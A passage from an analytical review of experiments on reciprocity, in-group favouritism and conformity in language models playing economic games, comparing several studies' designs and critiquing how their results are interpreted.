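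Affonso calls the Claude models and GPT-4.1 "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because the Gemini models almost never cooperate after a defection. But the two groups differ little in this respect. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro, and even Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than 5% of the time. The paper's introductory example of Claude Opus 4.6, in which it keeps cooperating after two defections in a row, is therefore not typical.

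The rates also combine results against different kinds of opponents. Some were programs that always defected, and these supplied many of the rounds that followed a defection. Refusing to cooperate with such a program is sensible and reveals little about how a model would treat a partner who defected once. Other programs played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move, so they kept cooperating only if the model did. A high rate of cooperation after cooperation therefore partly measures how consistently the model itself cooperated. The most advanced models also had only one trial per game and opponent, and the paper's totals for its two sets of trials don't add up to its overall total. Differences of a few points are too small to be reliable given these problems, but the broad contrast between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is large enough to hold despite them.

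The last round helps to separate repaying kindness from investing in future cooperation, because a player who defects in that round faces no retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, so its earlier cooperation looks like a way to keep the opponent cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, while people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Claude's cooperation therefore can't be entirely strategic, though Affonso notes that Claude may fail to work backwards from the end of the game, which would also produce cooperation in the final round.

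Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game and told the players only that future interactions were uncertain. GPT-4o contributed less over time when it played with o1, and o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. Both models adjusted to the other players' behavior, but the downward effect was stronger, and in groups with two of each model the contribution rate fell from about 58% to below 50%. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

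### Intention or outcome

An unkind act involves both a bad result and a choice to cause it. A model that treats a counterpart worse after such an act may be responding to the choice, or only to having ended up with less. People make this distinction when they excuse an accident. This also matters in practice, since a supplier who misses a deadline because of a flood causes the same loss as one who ignores the contract.

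A control version of Leng and Yuan's game would separate the effect of player A's intention from the effect of the outcome. A coin flip would select A's option, with the payoffs and the rest of the wording unchanged. The difference in responses between the two versions would then be the effect of A's intention.

Suppose a model chooses generously at these rates (the figures are invented):

| What happened first | Player A chose it | A coin flip chose it |
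|---|---|---|
| The model gained | 70% | 65% |
| The model lost | 45% | 60% |

Leng and Yuan's measure would give this model a reciprocity score of 25 percentage points (70 minus 45). The coin-flip column shows that 5 of those points come from the outcome alone. Another 5 are a reward for A's good intention, and the remaining 15 are a punishment for A's bad one. The control therefore also separates reward from punishment. It would also help detect copying, because a model that merely repeats the last option number would do so whether a person or a coin had selected it.

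Cox's trust-game experiment on people included a version of this control for kindness, but Leng and Yuan's experiment did not. Leng and Yuan attribute the GPT models' high scores to sensitivity to a counterpart's intentions, and suggest that Mistral 7B may have scored low because it could not recognise intentions. Both explanations are possible, but a model that responded only to its own gains and losses could produce the same high score.

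Akata and colleagues came closer to testing intention. They told GPT-4 in its prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes, a change that makes people more forgiving in similar games. GPT-4 then began to cooperate again after the other player defected. The added statement meant that the defection could have been a mistake, but it did not change how much GPT-4 lost from it.

But the statement about mistakes may instead have changed GPT-4's prediction of the other player's next move, since a player who defected by mistake is likely to cooperate next time. It might also have hinted that the experimenters wanted forgiveness. GPT-4 had no information about whether that particular defection was an accident.

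*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. In its games, random noise can turn an intended act of cooperation into a defection. After both players had defected, one type of agent went back to cooperating with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. The paper's explanation is that players who receive honest messages know what the sender means to do, so they can recognise an accidental defection. But messages also let players promise to cooperate in future, and a credible promise is a reason to cooperate even with someone who defected on purpose. A coin-flip control in a one-shot game would avoid this problem because there would be no later round to forecast.

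### Acts towards third parties

Models also respond to how a counterpart has treated someone else. In Leng and Yuan's tests of indirect reciprocity, the same seven models were more generous to a player who had helped a third party than to one who had harmed a third party. Mistral 7B again showed no significant effect.

GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral gave acts towards others about as much weight as acts towards themselves, whereas people typically respond more strongly to acts towards themselves. Leng and Yuan suggest that training may lead models to treat both kinds of act neutrally. A simpler possibility is that these models treat any past act as evidence of the counterpart's character, so it matters little whom the act affected. Leng and Yuan's experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

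Leng and Yuan found that when positive reciprocity appeared in GPT-4's written reasoning, the model was 17 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose generously if the counterpart had helped a third party. They found no such increase when the counterpart had helped GPT-4 itself.

Li and Shirado's punishment games suggest that some models are more willing to punish on behalf of others than for themselves. GPT-4o paid to punish 13 times out of 100 when it was the victim and 98 times when someone else was. o1 did so 4 and 59 times, while Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in every run of both games. Differences between the games may explain part of the gap for GPT-4o and o1. Still, a test in which the model was the only possible victim would have missed most of GPT-4o's willingness to punish.

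Reputation becomes more complicated when the third party has a reputation too. Suppose Priya refuses to cover a shift for Tom. Judged by the act alone, she has been unhelpful. If Tom never covers for anyone, her refusal may look like a fair response to his behaviour. The verdict on Priya then depends on what she did and whom she did it to:

| What the person did | Judging the act alone | Judging the act and the recipient |
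|---|---|---|
| Helped someone with a good reputation | Good | Good |
| Helped someone with a bad reputation | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone with a good reputation | Bad | Bad |
| Refused someone with a bad reputation | Bad | Good |

Theorists call the rule in the middle column image scoring and the one in the last column stern judging. Under milder rules, people can either help or refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without getting a bad reputation themselves.

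The choice of rule affects whether a group can discourage selfishness. Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad mark as the cheat, and others may then refuse to help that person. People who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to keep helping cheats. Stern judging removes that reason, but it requires everyone to know the recipient's reputation as well as the act. An error about one person's reputation can then lead to wrong judgments of everyone who deals with them.

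*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) uses a design that can show which rule a model follows. Leng and Yuan's experiment can't show this because the third party in it has no record. The researchers described three players' reputations and an action by one of them to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model to approve or disapprove of the action and give a reason of at most 15 words. They repeated every combination of reputations and action 50 times and recorded the share of approvals. If the verdict on an action changes when only the other players' reputations change, the model is not judging the act alone.

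Having three players also creates a problem that the table does not cover. Cooperating in this game benefits the whole group, so a player with one partner of good reputation and one of bad reputation cannot help the first without helping the second, or punish the second without hurting the first. Many real decisions have this structure, such as whether to put extra work into a team project when one member never contributes.

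The test is a limited measure of reciprocity. The prompts describe cooperation as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared result, which sounds praiseworthy even when the action is labelled only "X". The researchers also set the temperature to 0, so 50 matching verdicts are little more informative than one. The model also gives up nothing, even nominally, by approving or disapproving, and GPT-5 might approve of punishing a free-rider in a game but not give up points to do so itself.

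## What a group label does by itself

Leng and Yuan tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. Telling a model that its counterpart belonged to the same group had a substantial effect on only two, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B, the strongest models in the set. With an in-group counterpart, GPT-4 put 0.19 more weight on social welfare (the total payoff) and LLaMA 3 70B put 0.40 more, and both put much less weight on self-interest. LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3 8B moved slightly in the same direction, and the other models showed little or no effect.

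In the reasoning they wrote before choosing, the models mentioned cooperation with the in-group fairly often and competition with the out-group rarely. Mentioning in-group cooperation raised the chance of a generous choice by 6 to 19 percentage points, and mentioning out-group competition lowered it by 4 to 21. This looks more like extra generosity to the in-group than hostility to the out-group, whereas Chen and Li found that labels mostly made people treat the out-group worse. Stated reasons are weak evidence, though. A better test would compare the out-group choices with those from the games Leng and Yuan ran without groups, but their main analysis compares only in-group with out-group counterparts.

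### Free and costly giving

Chen measured the label effect on 18 newer models, 15 from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, in both the costless and the costly version of her task. These are some of the results, in points out of ten:

| Model | Costless | Costly |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
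| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

If a model splits the points evenly when the labels are hidden, an effect of 6.23 means that it gives about 8.1 points to the in-group candidate and 1.9 to the other when the labels are shown. An effect of 9.57 means that the out-group candidate gets almost nothing. When the models could not keep points for themselves, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. Letting them keep points reduced the effect in all 12, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. On gpt-4.1-mini, the effect, scaled to ten points, was about the same whether agents divided 4 coins or 100, and it did not depend on the number of agents or teams.

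The three models at the bottom of the table split the points evenly with or without labels. They are among the most capable that Chen tested, so Leng and Yuan's finding that stronger models respond more to groups doesn't extend to them. However, gpt-6-astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 do favour their own group after seeing its members favour one another.

Favouritism falls in the costly version partly because the models keep some of the points for themselves. Without a history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average. A model that keeps 8.7 has only 1.3 to give, so its favouritism cannot exceed 1.3 points, even if the in-group candidate gets all of it.

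In a follow-up test, gpt-4.1-mini kept about four points and showed a label effect of about 2.6. Assuming again that it treats the candidates equally when the labels are hidden, it gave the in-group candidate about 4.3 points and the out-group candidate 1.7. Chen describes this split as almost even, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 2.6. The in-group candidate received 72% of the points given, compared with 81% in the version where the model kept none. On these figures, the out-group candidate got nearly the same amount in both versions, and the points that the model kept came almost entirely from the in-group candidate.

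The label effect was smaller in the main costly run, at 1.84. If the model again gave away six points, the in-group received about 65% of them. So the label seems to matter less when giving has a cost, but the drop from 6.23 to 1.84 exaggerates the change.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The follow-up test came from Chen's attempt to find which part of the costless prompt produced such large effects. Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time and collected 72 answers to each version. With the original prompt, 54% to 58% of the splits gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut that share to 25%, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero.

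Deleting the sentence produced the more surprising result, because it changed nobody's payoff. The decider still had to give away all ten points, so a change in payoffs can't explain why all-or-nothing splits became less than half as common. Chen suggests that splitting points between two candidates with no points of its own at stake prompts a model to act out its group membership. Another possible explanation is that the sentence rules out self-interest as a reason for choosing, which leaves the label as the only visible difference between the candidates. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it fits her wider finding that the label effect can shift by several points with the wording when the decider has nothing at stake.

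The drop to zero in all-or-nothing splits is less informative. A decider that keeps four points can't give anyone ten, so these splits would disappear even if every point it gave away went to the in-group.

### Did earlier studies make giving free?

Chen writes that every published one-shot minimal-group result she knows of for language models comes from an allocation that cost the decider nothing, and she counts Leng and Yuan's study among them. That description does not fit their games, in which each option also set a payoff for the model. Sorting their 240 payoff combinations shows how often the model had something to lose:

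| What depends on the choice | Payoff combinations |
|---|---|
| The option that is better for A is worse for the model | 72 |
| The same option is better for both | 72 |
| Only A's payoff changes | 48 |
| Only the model's payoff changes | 48 |

The model's choice affected its own payoff in 192 of the 240 combinations, and helping A lowered that payoff in 72 of them. Only the other 48, where the choice changed only A's payoff, were free in Chen's sense.

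The two sets of results are still compatible. The label effect persisted in Chen's costly task, where the twelve OpenAI models with large effects in the costless task still had effects of 1.3 to 4.4 points. Leng and Yuan's results for GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B also suggest that a label can matter when the decider has a payoff of its own. Chen tested neither model, but gpt-4o and gpt-4.1, the closest relatives of GPT-4 in her study, had label effects of 1.81 and 1.55 points in the costly task.

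But Leng and Yuan's coefficients don't measure how much a model will give up for an in-group counterpart. Helping A lowers the model's own payoff in 72 of the 240 combinations, and A gains more than the model loses in only 22 of those. These 22 are the only combinations where social welfare and self-interest favour different options. The regression fits all 240 together, so the higher weight on social welfare could come largely from the 48 in which the model can help A without giving anything up.

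The lower weight on self-interest doesn't rule this out. When one option is better for both players, a model will probably choose it whatever the label. If the weight on social welfare goes up in those cases, the regression has to lower another weight to predict the same choice. Separate results for the 72 combinations in which helping lowers the model's own payoff would show how much of the label effect remains.

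The studies also differ in how they present counterparts. Leng and Yuan's model dealt with one counterpart at a time, and the researchers compared its answers across prompts. Chen's agents saw an in-group and an out-group candidate side by side, which makes group membership much more prominent. A model might favour its own group in a direct comparison but treat in-group and out-group counterparts the same when it deals with them separately.

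Chen's criticism of tasks in which the model has no stake is therefore better supported than her account of the earlier work. How a model divides resources between two labelled strangers in such a task is a poor guide to what it does when it has a stake. When models do have a stake, a label alone has a modest effect on many of them and almost none on several recent ones.

Studies of repeated interaction can't isolate the effect of a group label because the agents also have a history with each other. For example, in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran agents from six model families for 500 turns and found an in-group bias in trust when labels were visible.

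### Party, home town and school

Unlike a coloured slip of paper, a political party, home town or school might indicate something about a person. A decider could expect members of its own party to be more trustworthy, or to spend the money on something the decider approves of. If a real identity has a larger effect than an arbitrary label, the difference might therefore reflect these beliefs as well as favouritism.

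Leng and Yuan's main result pools their two minimal labels with the home-town and school ties, so it doesn't show whether a minimal label has an effect by itself. An average effect of 0.19 could mean 0.19 for each kind, or 0.38 for the two realistic ties and nothing for the two minimal labels. Their applied tests don't establish a general rule either. A shared affiliation had no significant effect on how GPT-4 or LLaMA 3 70B divided a $1,000 bonus, but a shared identity led GPT-4 to offer customers more compensation.

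Among group labels, political party has the best data for comparing models with people. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tried to reproduce four experiments in which American Democrats and Republicans played dictator or trust games. In all four, people gave or sent more money to members of their own party. They kept whatever they did not hand over, so favouring their party left them with less.

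Moon and colleagues used base models, which have learned only to continue text and can write in many voices. Further training turns a base model into the helpful assistant most users know. The researchers argue that this training suppresses negative human traits, so an assistant is a poor stand-in for people who have them.

To create the simulated people, the researchers asked base models interview questions from a project that collects Americans' life stories, and used each set of answers as a backstory. They matched each participant in the original experiments to the backstory with the closest demographic profile, then gave the model the instructions that the participant had read. They also told the model the year, reminded it of its identity and party during the simulation, and filtered out implausible answers.

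The table shows the partisan gap, which is the average amount people gave or sent to their own party minus the amount they gave or sent to the other. The simulated figures come from Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters:

| Experiment | Gap among people | Gap among simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
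| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.75 |

The match is close, but averaging the two parties hides some errors. In the 2019 trust game, the gap was too small for simulated Democrats (1.49, compared with 2.11 for real Democrats) and too large for simulated Republicans (2.00, compared with 1.76 for real Republicans). Simulated partisans also gave too much in the 2014 dictator game, by about 0.7 on average, which is as large as the partisan gap itself.

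The match also depended on adding the date and the consistency measures. Without them, the gap was 0.33 in the 2014 dictator game and only 0.04 in the 2015 trust game. Repeating a persona's party may have widened the gap simply by making the label more prominent. The models may also have learned from reports of the four original experiments, all published before the models appeared.

A party label in a short description reproduced real partisans' favouritism less reliably than a full backstory did. When Mistral-Small received only a brief first-person biography, its simulated Republicans showed too little favouritism in the 2014 dictator game, with a gap of 0.11 compared with 0.65 among real Republicans. Full backstories produced a gap of 0.58. For Democrats, the brief biography produced too much favouritism, with a gap of 1.05 compared with about 0.67 among real Democrats.

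Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to investigate why the gap in the dictator game was so much larger in 2019 than in 2014. The 2019 researchers had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. The two experiments also had different instructions and participants, so Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participants.

Switching to the 2019 instructions widened the gap by 1.18. Changing the year widened it by 0.40, and changing the participants made almost no difference. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. These results suggest that a party label's effect in the simulation depends heavily on how prominently the prompt displays it. Only a new experiment could show whether real people respond in the same way.

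A group label can affect a model's behavior even when the label is false. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper on agents labelled by model family, included a test with false labels and traced the drop in cooperation to the label in the prompt. Telling a model that its counterpart is a human or an AI could likewise affect its behavior, whether or not the label is true.

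### With and without a persona

The partisan results show how well a model can imitate a Democrat or a Republican, but not whom it would favour without an assigned party. An assistant dividing a bonus has no home town or party unless the prompt supplies one. Leng and Yuan's main tests and Chen's experiments fall between these cases because they give the model a group but no personality or life story.

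Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, with statements about individualism and collectivism. In some runs, the prompt first told the model to be a person who valued one of the two far more than the other. Across their experiments, adding a persona lowered agreement with the opposing values about three times as much as it raised agreement with the persona's own values.

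That resembles Chen and Li's finding that group labels mainly worsened the treatment of outsiders. But the persona described a strong preference for one set of values over the other, so the model may just be following the instruction when it agrees less with the opposing set. The scale could also contribute, since a model that already agrees strongly with a statement has little room to agree more.

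Dong and colleagues repeated the test with political statements and found that the models leaned towards Democratic positions when they had no persona, so a model without a persona is not necessarily neutral between political groups. This result does not show whether the lean would affect how a model divides money. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) found human-like group biases by asking 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", but this does not show whether those biases would affect a division of money either.

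Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much a one-sentence persona can change a model's responses by running several classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An agreeable persona described the model as someone who "values group harmony highly", and a disagreeable one described it as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". Other runs had no persona.

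Three of the experiments show how differently the same sentence can act:

- **Conformity:** the model judges the length of a line after several other agents have all given the same wrong answer. The score is how often it repeats their error.
- **Framing:** the model chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. The score is how much more often it picks the sure outcome when the prompt describes gains.
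- **Group favouritism:** the model divides points between members of two minimal groups. The score is the in-group's lead as a share of all the points.

These are the results for the textbook versions of the tasks, with prompts that named the experiment:

| Effect | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 83% | 97% | Eliminated |
| Framing | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Group favouritism | 0.22–0.25 | 0.22–0.25 | About 0.08 |

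The disagreeable persona removed conformity and reversed the framing effect, but it only weakened group favouritism. On Chen's ten-point scale, the in-group's lead fell from a little over 2 points to less than 1.

Personas had an even stronger effect in a reciprocity test, where another agent either did the model a favour or did not, and then made a costly request. The model always complied when given the agreeable persona and almost never when given the disagreeable one, and the favour made no difference in either case. Without a persona, the favour raised compliance in one version of the test and lowered it in another. A reciprocity test run with only one of these personas would therefore have shown only the persona's effect.

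Bose cautions that the effects may come from ordinary instruction-following, because the personas' wording overlaps with the behaviour being tested. Telling a model that it is comfortable disagreeing with others directly instructs it to resist a majority. The wording is less directly related to how the model divides points between groups, which may be why favouritism changed less.

Naming the experiment in the prompt could also have influenced the results. When the prompt did not name the conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority. The favouritism scores come from prompts that did name the study, so the model may have been reproducing a famous result. Favouritism was lower, at 0.13 to 0.15, when nonsense labels and a coin flip replaced the well-known Klee and Kandinsky groups, which is consistent with familiarity with the original study accounting for part of the effect.

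The model refused 10% to 24% of the allocations without a persona, depending on the version of the task, and less than 5% with either persona. The score covers only the allocations it agreed to make, so runs with and without a persona are scored on differently filtered sets of answers. Comparing the two personas is cleaner. In the textbook version, the model refused 2.5% of the time with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one, so refusals can't explain why favouritism was about three times as high with the agreeable persona.

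Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software that processed the answers did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies and classified these answers as formatting errors. Other studies that discard unreadable answers could be missing refusals in the same way.

Either persona greatly increased the model's tendency to divide points by group, but it is unclear why. Having any identity might be enough, or the effect might depend on something in these two descriptions. A persona with only a name would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose has not yet tested one.

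## Observed conduct, group norms and individual records

When giving has a cost, a bare label has only a modest effect on most models. Many of them favour their own group much more once they also have a record of how people have behaved. In Chen's costly task, this history effect was statistically positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and on 11 of them it came to about 3.5 to 8 points out of ten. Some examples:

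| Model | Label effect | History effect |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.91 | 8.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

If a model treats the candidates equally when it has neither labels nor a log, the two effects add up to its favouritism when it has both. For gpt-5.6-terra, the sum is 10, so the in-group candidate gets everything.

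Part of the history effect comes from models giving away more points. With a log, all but two of the OpenAI models cut what they kept to less than 3 of their ten points, which left more to divide unequally. Suppose gpt-4.1-mini gives away six points without a log, as it did in the follow-up test on prompt wording. Giving away all ten in the same proportions would raise its favouritism from 1.84 to about 3.1. It rose to about 5.6, so at least two thirds of the increase came from a more unequal split.

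The effect also grew with the length of the log. It reached its maximum with just two rounds for gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra, while gpt-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more partial after ten or more rounds.

The agent also favoured labelled newcomers it had never dealt with. On gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect towards them was 3.49 points, almost as large as the 3.77 points towards familiar peers.

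The size of the effect is uncertain because it can change with the wording of the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose cut gpt-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 and gpt-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. Only nine models had an effect above 2 points under all four wordings that Chen tried, and she limits her strongest claims to those nine.

### Scripted histories

A history effect could mean that agents become attached to their group over time, or that they repeat whatever pattern the log contains. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the live games, because most groups did favour themselves. Chen's scripted histories can distinguish between the two explanations. She hid the candidates' labels in these tests, but agents could still look up each candidate's group in the log.

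In the first script, each group favours itself. In the second, everyone splits the points evenly. In the third, members of the agent's own group favour the other group. A fourth script sets an individual's record against the group's: each group favours itself, but the in-group candidate has always been stingy to the agent, giving it 0 to 2 points out of ten, and the out-group candidate has always given it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism towards the in-group candidate, so a negative number means that the outsider got more:

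| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.2 | 5.98 | 1.56 | −5.20 | −2.49 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
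| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After a history of even splits, no OpenAI model favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points, and after the third script all 15 favoured the other group. These results do not fit a fixed attachment to a model's own group, which should produce some favouritism whatever the log contains.

The average of a model's scores in the first and third scripts also gives a rough estimate of any fixed attachment. This assumes that the attachment adds the same number of points to both scores, and that the model responds to the log equally strongly in each direction, so the two responses cancel out. For gpt-4.1 the estimate is (6.42 − 6.44) / 2, or −0.01. Across the 15 OpenAI models it ranges from about −0.6 to 0.6.

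The ten-point limit could hide a small attachment in models that score close to 9 in both directions. The even-split script doesn't have this problem, and gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism there was only 0.24. Some models, such as gpt-5.2, still favoured their own group by more than a point, so the evidence rules out a large fixed attachment more firmly than a small one.

The reversal also answers the objection that models only reproduce what they have read about minimal-group experiments. Chen points out that a model reciting those results would not follow its own group in favouring the out-group.

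The scripts explain why gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the live games. It opened every game with an even split, so it had a record of even splits to continue. When given a log in which groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group too. An even split in a live game is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay fair among players who behave differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own.

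### One person's record against the group's

In the fourth script, eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest (gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini) gave more to the stingy insider. The individual records still had some effect on the small models. Compared with the first script, favouritism fell from 5.73 to 2.11 in gpt-4o-mini, but only from 5.97 to 4.31 in gpt-4.1-mini.

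Capability may explain the division, since a model has to find the right person among about thirty log entries and weigh that person's conduct more heavily than the general pattern. When Chen showed the labels, the group became more influential again, and gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o went back to slightly favouring the insider.

The candidates had been stingy or generous to the agent itself, so this test concerns direct reciprocity. Chen describes the result as individual reputation overriding the group, but reputation usually includes how someone has treated other people. An outsider who had been generous only to third parties might do less well.

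With the labels hidden, giving the candidates new names (the alias control) removed almost all favouritism on 14 of the 15 models. On gpt-4.1 it fell by 5.9 points. The agents had been using names to look up individuals, which undermines the inference in earlier work that favouritism is a lasting group bias if it survives the removal of labels.

When the labels were visible, new names made almost no difference for 11 models and changed the results for the others by at most 1.4 points. So in the ordinary games, agents could apply the pattern in their logs using little more than the label.

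### Betrayal and repair

Chen next tested what happens when an agent's own group turns against it. After ten ordinary rounds, she added five scripted rounds in which two named members of the agent's group targeted it and the rest of the group went along. She asked the agents to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group, and subtracted the out-group rating from the in-group rating.

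That difference fell by 3 to 9 points and turned negative on every model. On 12 of the 15, agents also gave much less to members of their group who had taken no part. The agents mostly kept the points instead of giving them to the other side, much as Charness and Rabin's participants stopped making sacrifices for someone who had misbehaved. When Chen offered agents a move to a neutral third group for three of their ten points, at least 92% of agents on 14 models accepted.

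Persecution by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. Under persecution, the agents' statements also predicted their actions poorly. When a neutral group was available, no gpt-4.1 agent said it would leave its persecuted group, but all of them paid to leave when they were actually able to.

One of four things then happened. In one version nothing did, and in the others the two offenders apologised, the offenders returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. This table gives the difference in identification fifteen rounds after the persecution ended:

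| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | +0.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| gpt-6-astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models. Allocations followed the same order on gpt-5.6-terra, where in-group favouritism ended at 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand.

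Chen explains this through norms. The other members had gone along with the persecution for five rounds, so it looked like accepted behaviour in the group. An apology or repayment comes only from the two offenders, so the others still appear to accept the persecution, whereas a reprimand shows that they object. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing, whichever response had followed.

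Repayment alone is hard to accept as the reason the reprimand worked better than the restitution, since only the restitution gave the victim points. But the reprimand may also have worked by reassuring the victim that others would protect it. Chen could separate these explanations by having the group condemn the same conduct towards somebody else without mentioning the victim's own case.

### A member who cheats

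A single member's misconduct had a much narrower effect. In another set of scripted rounds, an in-group member who had not been involved before was caught cheating. With 14 of the 15 models, allocations to the cheat fell to zero and nearly every agent paid a point to disavow the cheat publicly. The agents' stated pride in their group fell with all 15 models, but their allocations to other members changed by less than a point with 14 of them.

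People sometimes judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Chen found no sign of it in language models. The older and smaller OpenAI models, along with o3, gave an in-group cheat 1 to 4.3 points more than an out-group cheat. This may still be consistent with human behaviour, because Chen and Li's participants were also less likely to punish an unkind move by someone from their own group.

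The agents also responded to the group's reaction. When the other members excused the cheat, the share of agents who paid to disavow the cheat fell to 8% for o3 and 44% for gpt-4.1. When the group condemned the cheat, the share of gpt-4.1 agents who paid to add their own disavowal fell from 100% to 67%.

Chen expected that if a member won a prize and shared it with the group, the agent would treat the whole group better, but allocations to other members hardly changed. She suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour, and that a single act affects only the reputation of the person who did it. This explanation fits the cheating result, though she proposed it after seeing the data. Models that already gave nearly everything to their own group also had little room to give more.

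### Is it conformity?

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group. The scripted histories support this explanation over a fixed attachment to the group, but reciprocity is harder to rule out. In the live games, each agent's log held only allocations in which it had taken part. It listed about ten choices of its own and twenty in which someone else had divided points between it and another agent. The agent therefore knew about others' conduct only from how they had treated it. If it then favoured its group, it might have been following a norm or repaying the group for treating it well.

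Two of Chen's other scripts split the self-favouring history by whose choices it recorded. When the log contained only the agent's own past choices, favouritism was still between 4.5 and 8.2 points on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Those agents had no record of receiving anything to repay, or of other people's choices to conform to. They may have been staying consistent with themselves or continuing a pattern in the text. When the log contained only other people's choices, favouritism was at least 2.9 points on 14 models, which either conformity or reciprocity could explain. A log of allocations between other people would distinguish the two.

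Language models also copy behaviour they have no good reason to follow. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of human choices that clearly did not reflect what the people preferred, and the models still followed them. If Chen's agents were doing something similar, "norm" may overstate what they took from the log. A useful test would be to show them the log of an unrelated society, whose customs should not apply to them.

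Shared identity can also outweigh what someone has said. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents with assigned personas accepted wrong answers much more often from peers with similar identities than from peers with dissimilar ones. This suggests that Chen's explanation may not extend to every kind of group bias. It doesn't contradict her results, because personas carry more meaning than a label such as Blue, and accepting an answer is different from giving away points.

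Her experiment on changing groups gives mixed evidence of attachment to a group. When agents could move to another group for free, including a richer one, none chose to on eight models and at most 10% did on six others. That looks like loyalty, although the agents typically said they were staying because fellow members had reciprocated their support. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of gpt-4o agents accepted, but almost none did on several of the stronger models. In scripted versions where the agent did move, it favoured strangers from its new group over strangers from its old one on 14 of 15 models. A lasting attachment to the old group should have prevented such a quick change.

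The finding that most of these models reproduce the group pattern in their logs is well supported for OpenAI's models, but only six of the tests included Claude, and each comparison used a small number of societies. Many of the newer models also gave points only to their own group, so much of the detail about how the mechanism works comes from the older gpt-4.x models. Claude Opus 5.5 followed one kind of norm much more readily than the other, so other companies' models may not behave like OpenAI's.

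### Small differences that accumulate

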